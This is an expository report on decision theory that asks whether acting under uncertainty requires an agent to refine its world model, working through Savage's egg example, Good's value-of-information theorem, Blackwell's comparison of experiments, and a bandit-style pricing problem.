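# Does acting under uncertainty require an agent to improve its model of the world?

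## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Decision theory is the study of how to choose among actions when their results depend on facts the chooser may not know. The standard rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with likelier outcomes counting for more. This average depends on what the chooser believes, so someone with poor beliefs can follow the rule and still end up badly. Anyone who has to act without knowing the facts therefore seems to have a reason to learn more about them. Statisticians, philosophers and, more recently, computer scientists have studied how strong that reason is and whether it ever amounts to a requirement, though they have not all asked the same question.

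Economists separate choice under risk, where the probabilities are given, as in a lottery, from choice under uncertainty, where the chooser has to supply them. Most choices outside games of chance are of the second kind. *Decision Theory* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015) gives the example of a mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a dangerous summit. She may have good weather statistics for the region, but she still has to judge whether the data are sound and whether they apply to the day of her climb.

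### The sixth egg

Savage (1954), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, describes a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl for an omelet and a sixth still unbroken. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away. If it is rotten and goes into the bowl, it ruins the other five. Jeffrey (1977), in *Savage's Omelet*, credits Savage's book with making Bayesian decision theory respectable and takes the egg example as his subject.

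Savage describes the outcomes only in words, so the numbers below are invented. Each outcome scores one point per egg in the omelet, minus 0.2 if there is a saucer to wash.

| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelet: 6 | no omelet, five good eggs lost: 0 |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash: 5.8 | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash: 4.8 |
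| Throw away | five-egg omelet, a good egg wasted: 5 | five-egg omelet: 5 |

The cook is an *agent*, something that chooses among actions and can do better or worse by some standard. Philosophers often reserve the word for beings that deliberate, but the wider use includes firms, animals and machines. Savage accepted part of this wider use, remarking that a theory built for a person may apply just as well to a family, a corporation or a nation.

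Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that the egg is good. That figure is her *credence*, a degree of belief given as a probability between 0 and 1. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by her credence that it will result:

EU(act) = Σ credence(state) × utility(outcome of the act in that state)

Breaking the egg straight into the bowl scores 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.4. Using the saucer scores 0.9 × 5.8 + 0.1 × 4.8 = 5.7, and throwing the egg away scores 5, so she should use the saucer. With these utilities, the saucer is the best choice for any credence between 0.2 and 0.96 that the egg is good. Below 0.2, she should throw the egg away unopened, and above 0.96, the risk to the bowl is too small to justify washing the saucer.

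Using the saucer gives the cook information about the egg. If she could see through the shell without effort, she would add the egg when it was good and bin it when it was rotten, for an expected utility of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.9. Without looking, the best she can do is 5.4. The difference of 0.5 is the *value of information*, which is the expected utility of choosing after learning minus the expected utility of choosing now. Using the saucer lowers her utility by only 0.2, so looking is worthwhile. *Free evidence* is evidence that an agent can get and process without losing any utility, and that leaves the available acts and their payoffs unchanged. The evidence from the saucer is not free in this sense, but a date stamp that the cook could hardly help seeing would come close.

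Suppose she now lowers the egg into a jug of water. Stale eggs tend to float, and she thinks that a good egg sinks nine times in ten and a rotten one floats nine times in ten. Her credences are therefore: good and sinks (0.81), good and floats (0.09), rotten and floats (0.09), rotten and sinks (0.01). The egg floats. *Conditionalization* is the rule that, after learning E, the new credence in any claim should equal the old credence in that claim given E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a procedure for applying it, which is to set every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero, then rescale the others by a common factor until they sum to 1. Here the two sinking possibilities drop to zero, and the two floating ones rise from 0.09 each to 0.5 each, so she would still use the saucer. Had the egg sunk, her credence that it was good would have risen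 to 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99, and she would have broken it straight into the bowl. *Conditionalization*, a chapter for *The Blackwell Companion to Epistemology*, explains the rule as the idea that learning should reflect one's past suppositions. What the cook believes on seeing the egg float should match what she already believed on the supposition that it would.

*Accuracy* is the closeness of credences to the truth. The Brier score measures it as the squared distance between a credence and the proposition's truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false, so a lower score is better. If the floating egg is in fact good, the cook's original credence of 0.9 scored (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, and her new one of 0.5 scores 0.25. She learned something true and responded to it correctly, but ended up further from the truth. She believes this happens with one good egg in ten. Claims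 about the benefits of evidence therefore have to include the qualification "in expectation".

Besides her opinion about this egg, the cook has some idea of what breaking it will do. That idea is part of her *world model*, which is whatever lets an agent predict the results of its actions. In the formal results, it is an estimate of the probability of each next state given the current state and action, P(next state | state, action). Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds that researchers also use the term more loosely, for video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. A model in any of these senses can leave out a great deal. Zhu's example is a mathematical model of the atmosphere, which includes only what is relevant to the forecast. Likewise, the cook needs to know very little about eggs to predict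 what breaking one will do.

A *policy* is a rule that specifies what an agent does in each situation, such as "always use the saucer." By definition it differs from a model, which yields a prediction rather than an action. The two are harder to separate in practice because, as Zhu notes, acting well often depends on capturing the relevant facts about the environment, at least implicitly.

### What "requires" can mean

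Must the cook find out more about the egg before she acts? At least three claims hide in that question.

The most modest claim is that a rational agent never does worse, in expectation, by having free evidence before it chooses. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967 under certain assumptions. This report calls it the free-evidence claim, where "free" means that getting the evidence takes none of the agent's time or resources. The claim only compares having the evidence with not having it, so an agent could accept it and never look for evidence.

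The keep-looking claim is that a rational agent goes on looking until its model is right. This does not follow from the free-evidence claim, although an agent that welcomes every further piece of evidence may seem to have no reason to stop. Evidence usually takes some effort to get, and the effort can outweigh the benefit. For the cook whose egg has sunk, certainty would now be worth about 0.06 of a point, but using the saucer would still lose her 0.2. She therefore breaks the egg into the bowl and accepts a one in 82 chance of ruining breakfast.

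The containment claim holds that an agent that acts competently must already contain a model of its world. Savage distinguished two ways to take a theory of choice, as a prediction of how people behave and as a standard for checking one's own decisions for consistency. The free-evidence and keep-looking claims are standards. The containment claim describes what an agent must contain if its behaviour is good enough, whatever anyone ought to do, so it is not a standard, and it is not quite a prediction either. *General agents contain world models* (2025) offers a proof of it for a certain class of idealised agents.

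A further claim is moral. It holds that one ought to seek the truth whatever one's goals, even if one does not care about the truth. Many readers will associate this claim with W. K. Clifford. Expected utility theory gives it no direct support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes that theory as the prevailing account of instrumental rationality, meaning rationality in the pursuit of whatever ends an agent has. Truth then has *instrumental value*, or value as a means to something else. If an agent happens to care about the truth itself, it enters her utilities like anything else she cares about.

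That also goes further than saying that accuracy has *final value*, value for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) surveys a programme in which philosophers score beliefs by their epistemic value, apart from the payoffs of the acts they lead to, and derive standards of rational belief from the scores. Someone in that programme could call a cook with incoherent credences irrational without calling her blameworthy.

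The claims can hold or fail separately. A satellite navigation unit with a map fixed at the factory contains a model and uses it to pick good routes, but it will keep sending drivers to a bridge that closed last year. This is consistent with the containment claim. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) describes the agent in the original theorem as a deterministic policy that pursues goals. Such a policy can contain a model that nothing ever corrects.

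The cook with the sunken egg is in the reverse position. She values evidence and would take any she could get without effort or loss, but she rationally stops gathering it before she knows the truth. A cook who uses the saucer out of habit is different again. She may make good omelets for years without forming an opinion about any particular egg. She seems to be a counterexample to the containment claim, although a single kitchen habit is a very limited competence.

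The moral claim differs most clearly from the others when the answer to a question cannot affect any decision. Suppose the cook has already thrown the egg away. Whether it was good makes no difference to anything she will do next, so the value of that information is zero. A duty to seek the truth, if it had no exceptions, would still require her to check. A gambler who feels no such duty may nevertheless study past results with great care because doing so is profitable.

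### Two ways to refine a model

An agent can improve its model by changing its credences within a fixed *partition*, a set of possible answers of which exactly one is true. In the float test, the possible answers were that the egg was good and that it was rotten, and the test changed only the cook's credence in each. Conditionalization changes credences in this way, and Good's theorem assumes that the agent learns by conditionalizing.

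Sharpening also covers uncertainty about what an act would do. Savage considers a cook who does not know whether an egg is rotten, or whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet. Savage replaces the two states, good egg and rotten egg, with four, one for each combination of the egg's condition and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet. The cook's uncertainty about the consequences of her acts then becomes uncertainty about which state is actual, and the formula for expected utility still applies.

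The remedy works only if the cook has already thought of the relevant possibility. Suppose that someone boiled half a dozen eggs last night and put them back in the carton, and the cook never considered that an egg might be hard-boiled. Conditionalizing cannot add that possibility, because it only sets her credence in some existing possibilities to zero and rescales her credence in the rest. She has to add the possibility, or in other cases a cause she had not considered, and then assign it some credence.

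Decision theorists call her earlier condition unawareness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory distinguishes an agent who does not suspect that anything is missing from one who does. An agent who suspects nothing cannot take the gap into account, but one who suspects a gap may want to estimate how likely the missing state is, and how good or bad its outcome would be, before she decides. Grant and Quiggin suggest that she reason by induction from past occasions when she thought of something new. De Canson holds that she should in any case assign some positive probability to there being relevant possibilities she is unaware of.

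The economists Karni and Vierø defend a principle they call Reverse Bayesianism, on which an agent who becomes aware of a new possibility should keep the ratios among her credences in the old ones. If the cook starts with her original credence of 0.9 that the egg is good and then gives "hard-boiled" a credence of 0.2, good and rotten keep their odds of nine to one and fall to 0.72 and 0.08. Steele and Stefánsson have criticised the principle, as has Mahtani, and problem cases are easy to construct. If it occurs to the cook that the egg may have come from a second carton, a month old, that thought is itself a reason to change the old odds.

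Savage doubted that anyone could list every possible state of the world. He wrote that the maxim "Look before you leap", carried to its extreme, would have a person choose one policy for the rest of life after considering all of those states, and he thought this was beyond human powers even for planning a picnic or playing chess. People instead work in small worlds, which ignore most distinctions between states, and he could formulate no general criteria for selecting them. An agent can therefore hold careful credences over a badly chosen list of states, and further evidence about the states on the list may do little to reveal that the list is flawed.

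The following cases test these claims one at a time. The first involves a bettor and a free forecast, where the argument for evidence is strongest. Later cases change the assumptions behind that argument. The containment claim and the moral claim each have their own case.

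## A bettor offered a free forecast: why evidence has value

In *Rational Aversion to Information*, the philosopher Sven Neth uses a horse race to introduce Good's theorem, the result behind the free-evidence claim. Two horses, A and B, race tomorrow, and a bettor thinks they are equally likely to win. She can back A, back B or keep her money. A winning bet earns $1 and a losing bet loses $2. If a dollar counts as one unit of utility, each bet has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. Keeping her money has an expected utility of 0, so she should not bet if she must choose now.

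Suppose she can hear an accurate weather report for tomorrow before she decides. She thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely, and she gives A a 3/4 chance of winning in the rain and B a 3/4 chance in sunshine. If the report is for rain, backing A has an expected utility of 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25. If it is for sunshine, backing B has the same expected utility. Without the report, her best option is worth 0, so the report is worth 0.25 to her.

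She may still regret listening to the forecast. By her own estimate, the favoured horse loses one race in four, and she then loses $2 on a race she would otherwise not have bet on. Good's conclusion, as Neth states it, is only that she cannot foresee that learning will make her worse off.

### The proof

The table gives the expected utility of each act under each report, and the average over the two.

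| Act | Report of rain (probability 1/2) | Report of sunshine (probability 1/2) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Back A | 0.25 | −1.25 | −0.5 |
| Back B | −1.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Keep the money | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best act for each report | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A bettor who waits for the forecast can take the best figure in each column, instead of having to pick one act now and accept its average. Good's theorem generalises this to any finite set of acts and any free evidence.

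Write P for the agent's credences, u(a, s) for the utility of act a in state s, and E for any one of the things she might learn. The expected utility of an act once she has learned E is

EU(a | E) = Σ P(s | E) × u(a, s), summing over the states s.

Her present credence in each state is the average of the credences she might have after learning, weighted by how likely she is to learn each thing. The same therefore goes for the expected utility of an act:

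EU(a) = Σ P(E) × EU(a | E), summing over the possible evidence E.

Let a* be the act that is best by her present credences. Choosing now is worth EU(a*), which by the last formula equals Σ P(E) × EU(a* | E).

If she waits and learns E, she will choose whichever act has the highest expected utility given E. Since a* is still available, that act is at least as good as a*:

max EU(a | E) ≥ EU(a* | E), for every E.

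Multiplying both sides by P(E) and adding up over everything she might learn gives

Σ P(E) × max EU(a | E) ≥ Σ P(E) × EU(a* | E) = max EU(a).

The left side is the value of learning and then choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. As Schwarz puts it in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima.

The two sides are equal only if a* does as well as any other act under every E with nonzero probability. Evidence is therefore worthless exactly when one act is best whatever she learns, even if another act sometimes ties with it. For example, if a forecast raised the favourite's chance to exactly 2/3, backing the favourite would be as good as keeping the money. Keeping the money would still be among the best acts whichever forecast she received, so the forecast would be worth nothing.

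In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow explain the inequality by imagining a government that wants to maximise its citizens' total net income. It can impose one tax regime on the whole country, or it can give each of the fifty states the regime that works best there. With the second option, income in each state is at least as high as it would be under any uniform regime, so the national total is too. Each state corresponds to something an agent might learn.

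The result also follows from counting policies. The bettor has three policies without the report and nine with it, since she can pair any of three acts with a report of rain and any of three with a report of sunshine. Three of the nine ignore the report, such as "back A whatever the weather". These are the three she had before, so the best of the nine cannot be worse than the best of those three. Conditionalization ensures that, when the report comes, she picks the act she would have chosen for it in advance.

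### The assumptions

The algebra takes only a few lines, but it depends on many assumptions about the agent and her situation. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, and Neth identify most of the following conditions.

- The agent has one credence function and one utility function, and she ranks acts by expected utility, both before and after she learns.
- She is certain that she will conditionalize on what she learns and then choose the act that is best by her new credences. Neth points out that the proof needs this certainty. Being someone who does in fact conditionalize is not enough.
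- The things she might learn form a partition. She learns the true member of it, and nothing else.
- The evidence is free, so it costs her nothing and every act open to her now will still be open afterwards.
- Her utilities stay the same, and she neither enjoys nor dreads the information itself.
- Getting the evidence does not change the facts on which her payoffs depend. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and lights it to make sure that it is.
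- The state of the world does not depend on which act she chooses. Backing A neither helps A to win nor gives her a reason to think that it will.
- If there are infinitely many states, her credences must be countably additive, which means that her credence in an infinite list of exclusive possibilities is the sum of her credences in each. The horse race has too few states for this to matter.
- The person who learns is the person who chooses. Neth notes that the argument fails, as Good himself observed in 1974, when one person decides whether another should have more information before acting.

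Good's theorem requires that looking not affect the payoffs. Pruss (2026) makes this precise by holding fixed what looking would show. Given that a coin has landed heads, a bet on heads must be worth as much to someone who has not looked as to someone who has. In the horse race, backing A on a rainy day must be worth the same to a bettor who missed the report as to one who heard it. Requiring only that each bet have the same expected utility whether or not the agent has looked would exclude cases the theorem ought to cover. Pruss's example is a coin that someone has already tossed, with one bet that pays a dollar on heads and another that pays a dollar on tails. People who bet on heads without looking win half the time, while people who bet on heads after looking win nearly always, because they have seen the coin.

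The list does not require a trustworthy source. Ahmed and Salow imagine a tipster whom the bettor may think unreliable, and the proof requires only that she have some opinion of how unreliable he is. If she thinks he knows nothing, his tip will not change her credences and she will ignore it. If she thinks he names the losing horse three times in four, she can back the other horse, and his tip is as useful to her as the weather report.

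The theorem also does not support an agent who goes on learning forever. Skyrms imagines someone who always has more free information available and can always put off the decision. If she follows the rule "take any free evidence before choosing", she never chooses. Good's proof compares choosing now with learning first and then choosing, so it does not apply to a policy that never reaches a choice. An agent can therefore accept that free evidence is worth taking before a decision without accepting that it should always keep looking, even when all the evidence is free.

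### The question Good was answering

Good wrote his three-page note of 1967 in reply to a puzzle from A. J. Ayer, who had also used a horse race. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the history. Ayer was attacking the view that a probability is a logical relation between a claim and a body of evidence. On that view, there is one probability that the horse Eclipse will win given that the champion jockey is riding, and another given everything the bettor knows, including that fact, and both are correct. Ayer asked in 1957 why anyone should prefer to bet on the probability that takes in more evidence. Good answered that the bettor can expect to do better by using it, and remarked that the connection had been "overlooked by seventeen distinguished philosophers of science".

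Good argued that his theorem covers not only gathering new evidence but also using evidence the bettor already has, which was what Ayer had asked about. She can treat what she already knows as a record, and consulting that record is itself an observation, usually an almost free one.

John Maynard Keynes found the same question "highly perplexing" in 1921, and Frank Ramsey answered it within a few years. In *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, Ramsey (1990) calculates how much an agent gains by learning whether a proposition K is true, and concludes that the gain is positive unless K is irrelevant to what she is betting on. He left the argument in manuscript, and Skyrms found it in an archive in 1986. Savage proved a version of the theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics*. Good acknowledged two later treatments, by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer in 1961 and by Dennis Lindley in 1965.

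Torsell adds a forerunner whom this literature had neglected, Janina Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw who had spent a year in Cambridge. In 1931 she published a paper on why people prefer probabilities that take in more data. She considered a long series of bets and gave two arguments. In one, she assumed that the bettor's probabilities match the actual frequencies of events, and showed that a bettor with more information will come out at least as far ahead. This did not satisfy her because she saw no necessary connection between probabilities and frequencies. In the other, which is close to Good's argument, she dropped the assumption that the probabilities of the outcomes match their frequencies and compared the gains that the bettor *expects*.

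Suppose the horse favoured by the weather really does win three races in four. Over 100 races, a bettor who follows the report wins 75 bets, loses 25 and finishes $25 ahead. Now suppose she has the horses the wrong way round, and A wins only a quarter of its races in the rain. She will still value the report at $0.25 a race, but she will finish $125 down. Good's theorem still holds for her, because it concerns what she expects given her own credences. Her evidence about the weather was accurate and free, but she was wrong about what the weather meant for the horses, so acting on the evidence made her poorer. A record of past results would also be free evidence, and it would in time correct her beliefs unless she had ruled out the possibility that A dislikes rain, but until then she would do better to ignore the report.

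### When greater accuracy is worth nothing

A bet on a horse with probability q of winning has an expected utility of q − 2(1 − q) = 3q − 2, so it beats keeping the money only when q is above 2/3. If a forecast always leaves one of the two horses as favourite, with a probability q of winning, and is equally likely to favour either, the bettor's expected Brier score after the forecast is q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² = q(1 − q).

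| Favourite's probability after the forecast | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Value of the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 (no news) | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.75 (the weather report) | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.7 |
| 1 (the winner) | 0 | 1 |

Knowing the winner in advance would be worth 1, because the bettor would win every bet. Decision theorists call this the value of perfect information, and no evidence about the race can be worth more. The weather report is imperfect information and is worth a quarter as much.

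The forecast that moves the favourite to 0.6 improves the bettor's expected accuracy, from 0.25 to 0.24, but has no value for her decision, because she will keep her money whether or not she hears it and whichever horse it favours. If she cares only about the race, she has no reason to make even a small effort to hear it.

Skyrms shows why evidence has value by graphing the expected utility of the bettor's best act against her credence that A will win. Below 1/3 the curve slopes down, because the best act is to back B and B's chances are falling. Between 1/3 and 2/3 it is flat at 0, and above 2/3 it rises as A becomes worth backing. The curve is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on it never passes below it. Evidence splits the bettor's present credence into several possible later ones, and its value is the height of the straight line above the curve at her present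 credence. For the weather report, the line joins the points at 1/4 and 3/4 and passes 0.25 above the curve at 1/2. For the weaker forecast, the line joins the points at 0.4 and 0.6, which both lie on the flat stretch, so its height above the curve is 0 and the forecast has no value.

This need not conflict with Ramsey's conclusion that any relevant evidence brings a gain. On Skyrms's account of the manuscript, Ramsey's agent adjusts her act continuously, like a bettor who can vary her stake by any amount. Any small change in her credence therefore changes the best act slightly, and the curve has no flat stretch. The bettor at this race has only three acts, so a small change in her credences usually won't change which one is best.

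It also follows that the returns to better forecasts need not diminish. Here, raising the favourite's probability from 0.5 to 2/3 brings nothing, and any further rise brings a gain three times its size. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, traces this observation to the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz in 1984. He also finds that it depends on how the amount of information is measured. Under one natural measure returns never increase, while under another they almost always increase over some range. This matters when evidence isn't free, because an agent who finds a little evidence useless may have stopped just short of the amount that would have helped.

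Accuracy and decision value come together again for an agent who does not know which decisions lie ahead. Suppose that someone will offer the bettor a ticket that pays $1 if A wins, at a price c that is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. She buys if c is below her credence p. Let x be 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses. Averaged over all the prices she might meet, her gain is

∫₀ᵖ (x − c) dc = xp − p²/2 = x/2 − (x − p)²/2.

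The last term is half her Brier score, so any improvement in accuracy is worth money to this bettor, at half a cent for every 0.01 reduction in the score. The forecast that was useless at the track is now worth $0.005. The case for improving a model in general is therefore stronger for an agent that will face many decisions it cannot foresee than for an agent with one decision, which needs accuracy only near the credences at which its choice would change.

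### Comparing sources of evidence

In a theorem published in 1951 and generalised in 1953, the statistician David Blackwell showed when one source of evidence is better than another for everybody. He used *experiment* to mean any source that produces signals with known probabilities in each state of the world. The weather report is such an experiment on the race. It forecasts rain with probability 3/4 if A is going to win and 1/4 if B is going to win.

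Suppose the bettor has no radio and relies on a friend to pass on the weather report. The friend is careless, and three times in ten he tells her the opposite of what he heard, regardless of which horse will win. When he says "rain", she should be 0.7 confident that the report was for rain, so her credence that A will win is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6. His errors have turned the weather report into the worthless forecast in the table. Statisticians call this *garbling*, which means adding noise to a signal without adding any information about the state.

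Someone who hears the report directly can do anything that someone who hears it from the friend can do. She can reverse the report three times in ten, by drawing one of ten cards, and act on the result. The report is therefore at least as useful as the friend for any decision. Blackwell also proved the converse, that if one experiment is at least as useful as another for every set of acts and payoffs, the second can be produced by garbling the first.

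The condition is so demanding that it leaves many sources unranked. For example, it doesn't rank a handicapper, whose analysis always moves the favourite's probability of winning to 0.65, against a stable hand who learns the winner in one race out of twenty and tells the bettor, but knows nothing about the other races.

| Source | Expected Brier score | Value if a bet wins 1 or loses 2 | Value if a bet wins 1 or loses 1 |
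| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handicapper | 0.2275 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Stable hand | 0.2375 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The handicapper leaves the bettor with more accurate credences, but at the odds in Neth's race only the stable hand is useful to her. At even odds, the handicapper is six times as valuable as the stable hand. Since each is better for some decision, neither is a garbling (a noisier version) of the other, and no single score can rank the two for every agent who might consult them. When one source is a garbling of another, however, its expected Brier score is no better than the original's, and it is no more valuable for any decision.

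One can also hold the evidence constant and compare decisions. De Lara (2026) shows that if one decision problem makes information more valuable than another does, it amounts to the other problem together with a separate one, with the payoffs added. A bettor faces such a combined problem when a colleague also offers her an even-money bet. Every forecast is worth at least as much to her as before, and the one that moves the favourite's probability to 0.6, which used to be worthless, is now worth 0.2.

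### Uncertain evidence and unsettled values

The bettor may not get a clear report. Suppose she glimpses the forecast on a television across a crowded bar and comes away 90 per cent sure that the map showed rain. She has learned something, but she has not become certain of any proposition about the map, so she cannot conditionalize on one. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, called probability kinematics. The glimpse sets her new credence in rain or sunshine, while her credence in each horse *given* the weather stays the same. Her credence that A will win becomes 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7, just enough to make a bet worthwhile, with an expected utility of 0.1. If the glimpse had left her only 80 per cent sure of rain, her credence in A would have been 0.65 and she would not have bet.

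Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proved that free information of this uncertain kind never has negative value either, and that Savage and Good's result is a special case. Skyrms sketches the argument. Before the glimpse, the bettor can list the credences it might leave her with. She can then treat "the glimpse will leave me 90 per cent sure of rain" as if it were the evidence, and use statements of that form in Good's proof.

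This works only if she trusts the process. Skyrms expresses this trust as a condition, M, which requires that her current credence in any claim, on the supposition that her later credence in it will be some number, equal that number. For example, on the supposition that she will end up 90 per cent sure of rain, her credence in rain now must be 90 per cent. An agent who conditionalizes on the members of a partition satisfies M automatically. Skyrms shows that the theorem requires little beyond M. The agent need not be able to say what she will observe, or even observe anything, since she might change her credences just by thinking. If the bettor suspects that the glimpse will mislead her, M fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

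These results still take her values as given. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) offer a counterpart to Good's theorem for an agent who has not fully worked out what she wants. In their sense, she refines an act when she distinguishes several ways of carrying it out that she had not thought about separately and decides how much each is worth.

Suppose the bettor is choosing between a day at home, which she rates at 5, and a day at the races, which she rates at 4. She has never considered whether she would rather stand at the rail with the crowd or sit in the quiet grandstand, and for all she knows she might end up in either place. She expects that if she thought about it, she would rate one at 6 and the other at 2, but she cannot yet tell which. Thinking about it first would lead her to go to the races and choose the place she rates at 6, instead of staying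 at home for a 5.

London and Mohseni impose two conditions on an agent's expectations about such reflection. Their *refinement reflection principle* requires the value she now gives an act to equal the value she expects to give it after refining it. The bettor complies, since the average of 6 and 2 is 4. Someone who expected the races to look better on reflection would violate the principle, because she should already have raised her rating. The second condition, *refinement uncertainty*, is that she thinks there is some chance the finer acts will differ in value. London and Mohseni use a framework developed by Ethan Bolker and Jeffrey, which treats acts, states and outcomes all as propositions that an agent can keep dividing. They prove that, under broad conditions, pausing to refine has strictly positive expected utility, whereas Good's theorem shows only that free evidence does no harm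 in expectation.

The gain arises because the better of two unequal options is worth more than any average that gives weight to both. So refining the act the bettor already ranks first always helps in expectation, while refining a lower-ranked act helps only if some version of it might turn out better than the first. If the day at home were worth 7, she would stay there whatever she discovered about the grandstand. The gain also disappears if she has already counted on it. A bettor who trusted herself to find the better spot on arrival would have rated the races at 6 from the start.

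London and Mohseni also apply refinement to conflicts between agents. An arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and at first each sees only a choice between dividing it and fighting over it. Then the arborist realises that he mainly wants the seeds, and the baker that she mainly wants the rind. Once they distinguish the ways of dividing the orange, they find one that gives him the seeds and her the rind. London and Mohseni prove that refinement turns two-player zero-sum games into positive-sum ones in expectation, and that in a standard model of bargaining it makes every party better off in expectation. Good's guarantee about evidence can fail in these settings.

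The formula for the gain compares the best option after refining with the best option before, but subtracts nothing for the time spent. If the bettor misses her train to the racecourse because she is still thinking about the grandstand, she has to weigh the missed race against whatever she learned about her own tastes.

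## A seller testing prices: when learning costs reward

Unlike the bettor, who can hear the weather forecast without backing a horse, a shopkeeper usually has to raise her price to find out whether people would pay more, and she loses sales if they won't. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) studied a seller who has a finite list of prices to choose from, does not know how well her product would sell at each, and learns only from what customers do at the price she has set. He asked whether a seller who prices optimally is certain to learn the truth about demand eventually. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, report that his answer was, in general, no. Good's theorem does not apply to her, because it covers only evidence that costs nothing.

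### Exploring and exploiting

The *two-armed bandit* of Rothschild's title is a slot machine with two levers. The levers pay out at different rates, which the gambler does not know. Each pull gives her a chance of a prize and some evidence about the lever she pulled. She must divide her pulls between *exploitation*, using the lever that looks best so far, and *exploration*, trying one that looks worse but might turn out better.

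*The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) traces the problem to a 1933 paper by the biostatistician W. R. Thompson, who had medical trials in mind. A doctor testing two treatments learns which is better only by giving some patients the worse one. Thompson thought the problem would matter most where data come in slowly or where the individuals treated are valuable. The problem later became known as impossible. Jacko quotes the mathematician Peter Whittle's story that it so exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as an instrument of sabotage.

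How much an agent should explore depends on how much she cares about later rewards. A *discount factor* is the number, between 0 and 1, by which she multiplies the value of a reward for each round she has to wait for it. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes next round and 0.81 if it comes the round after. A reward of 1 in every round, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The discount factor can reflect impatience, interest rates, or the risk that the game will end. A shopkeeper who thinks she has a one-in-ten chance of going out of business after each round should use a discount factor of 0.9 even if she is perfectly patient.

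### Giving up after four refusals

Suppose one customer comes into the shop each round. At the usual price, every customer buys and the shopkeeper makes a profit of 0.2 per sale. She is considering a much higher price, which would bring a profit of 1 per sale. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the high price is good, meaning each customer has an even chance of paying it, and a 50% chance that it is bad, meaning nobody will ever pay it. Her discount factor is 0.9.

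A single sale at the high price would show that the price is good, since a bad price would never produce a sale. She would then charge the high price forever, expecting 0.5 a round, which is worth 5 in total, compared with 2 for charging the usual price forever. With each successive refusal, her credence that the high price is good falls from 1/2 to 1/3, then to 1/5, 1/9 and 1/17.

Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2018), in *On the Optimal Amount of Experimentation in Sequential Decision Problems*, describe the best policy for problems of this form, with one safe option and one risky option that is either good or bad. The agent should keep trying the risky option while her credence that it is good is above some cut-off, then switch to the safe one permanently. To find the cut-off here, let p be the credence at which the shopkeeper is exactly indifferent between giving up now and trying once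 more. One more refusal would push her below the cut-off, so she would give up after it. Therefore

0.5p × (1 + 0.9 × 5) + (1 − 0.5p) × 0.9 × 2 = 2.

The first term on the left covers a sale, which brings 1 at once and 5 from the next round on. The second covers a refusal, after which she goes back to the usual price. The solution is p = 0.2/1.85, or about 0.108. She should still try the high price when her credence is 1/9, or about 0.111, but not when it is 1/17, so she gives up after four refusals.

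Even if the high price is good, there is a 1/16 chance that four customers in a row will refuse it. If they do, the shopkeeper abandons the better price forever. Later customers can't change her mind, because everyone buys at the usual price whether or not the high price is good. Economists call this *incomplete learning*.

A *myopic* seller, who considers only the profit from the next customer, would charge the high price only while 0.5p is above 0.2, or p is above 0.4. She gives up after one refusal, so she abandons a good price half the time.

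| Refusals before giving up | Chance of abandoning a good price | Expected discounted profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (never tries it) | 1 | 2.000 |
| 1 (myopic) | 1/2 | 2.725 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3.006 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3.092 |
| 4 (optimal) | 1/16 | 3.095 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 3.063 |
| Never gives up | 0 | 2.500 |

A seller who never gives up on the high price will have the most accurate beliefs in the long run. If the price is good, she is practically certain to make a sale eventually, and if it is bad, her credence that it is good will fall towards zero. She is following the keep-looking claim literally, but she earns less than the myopic seller, who gives up at the first refusal. Information would still be worth having if it were free: with a survey that told her the truth before she opened, her expected profit would be 3.5.

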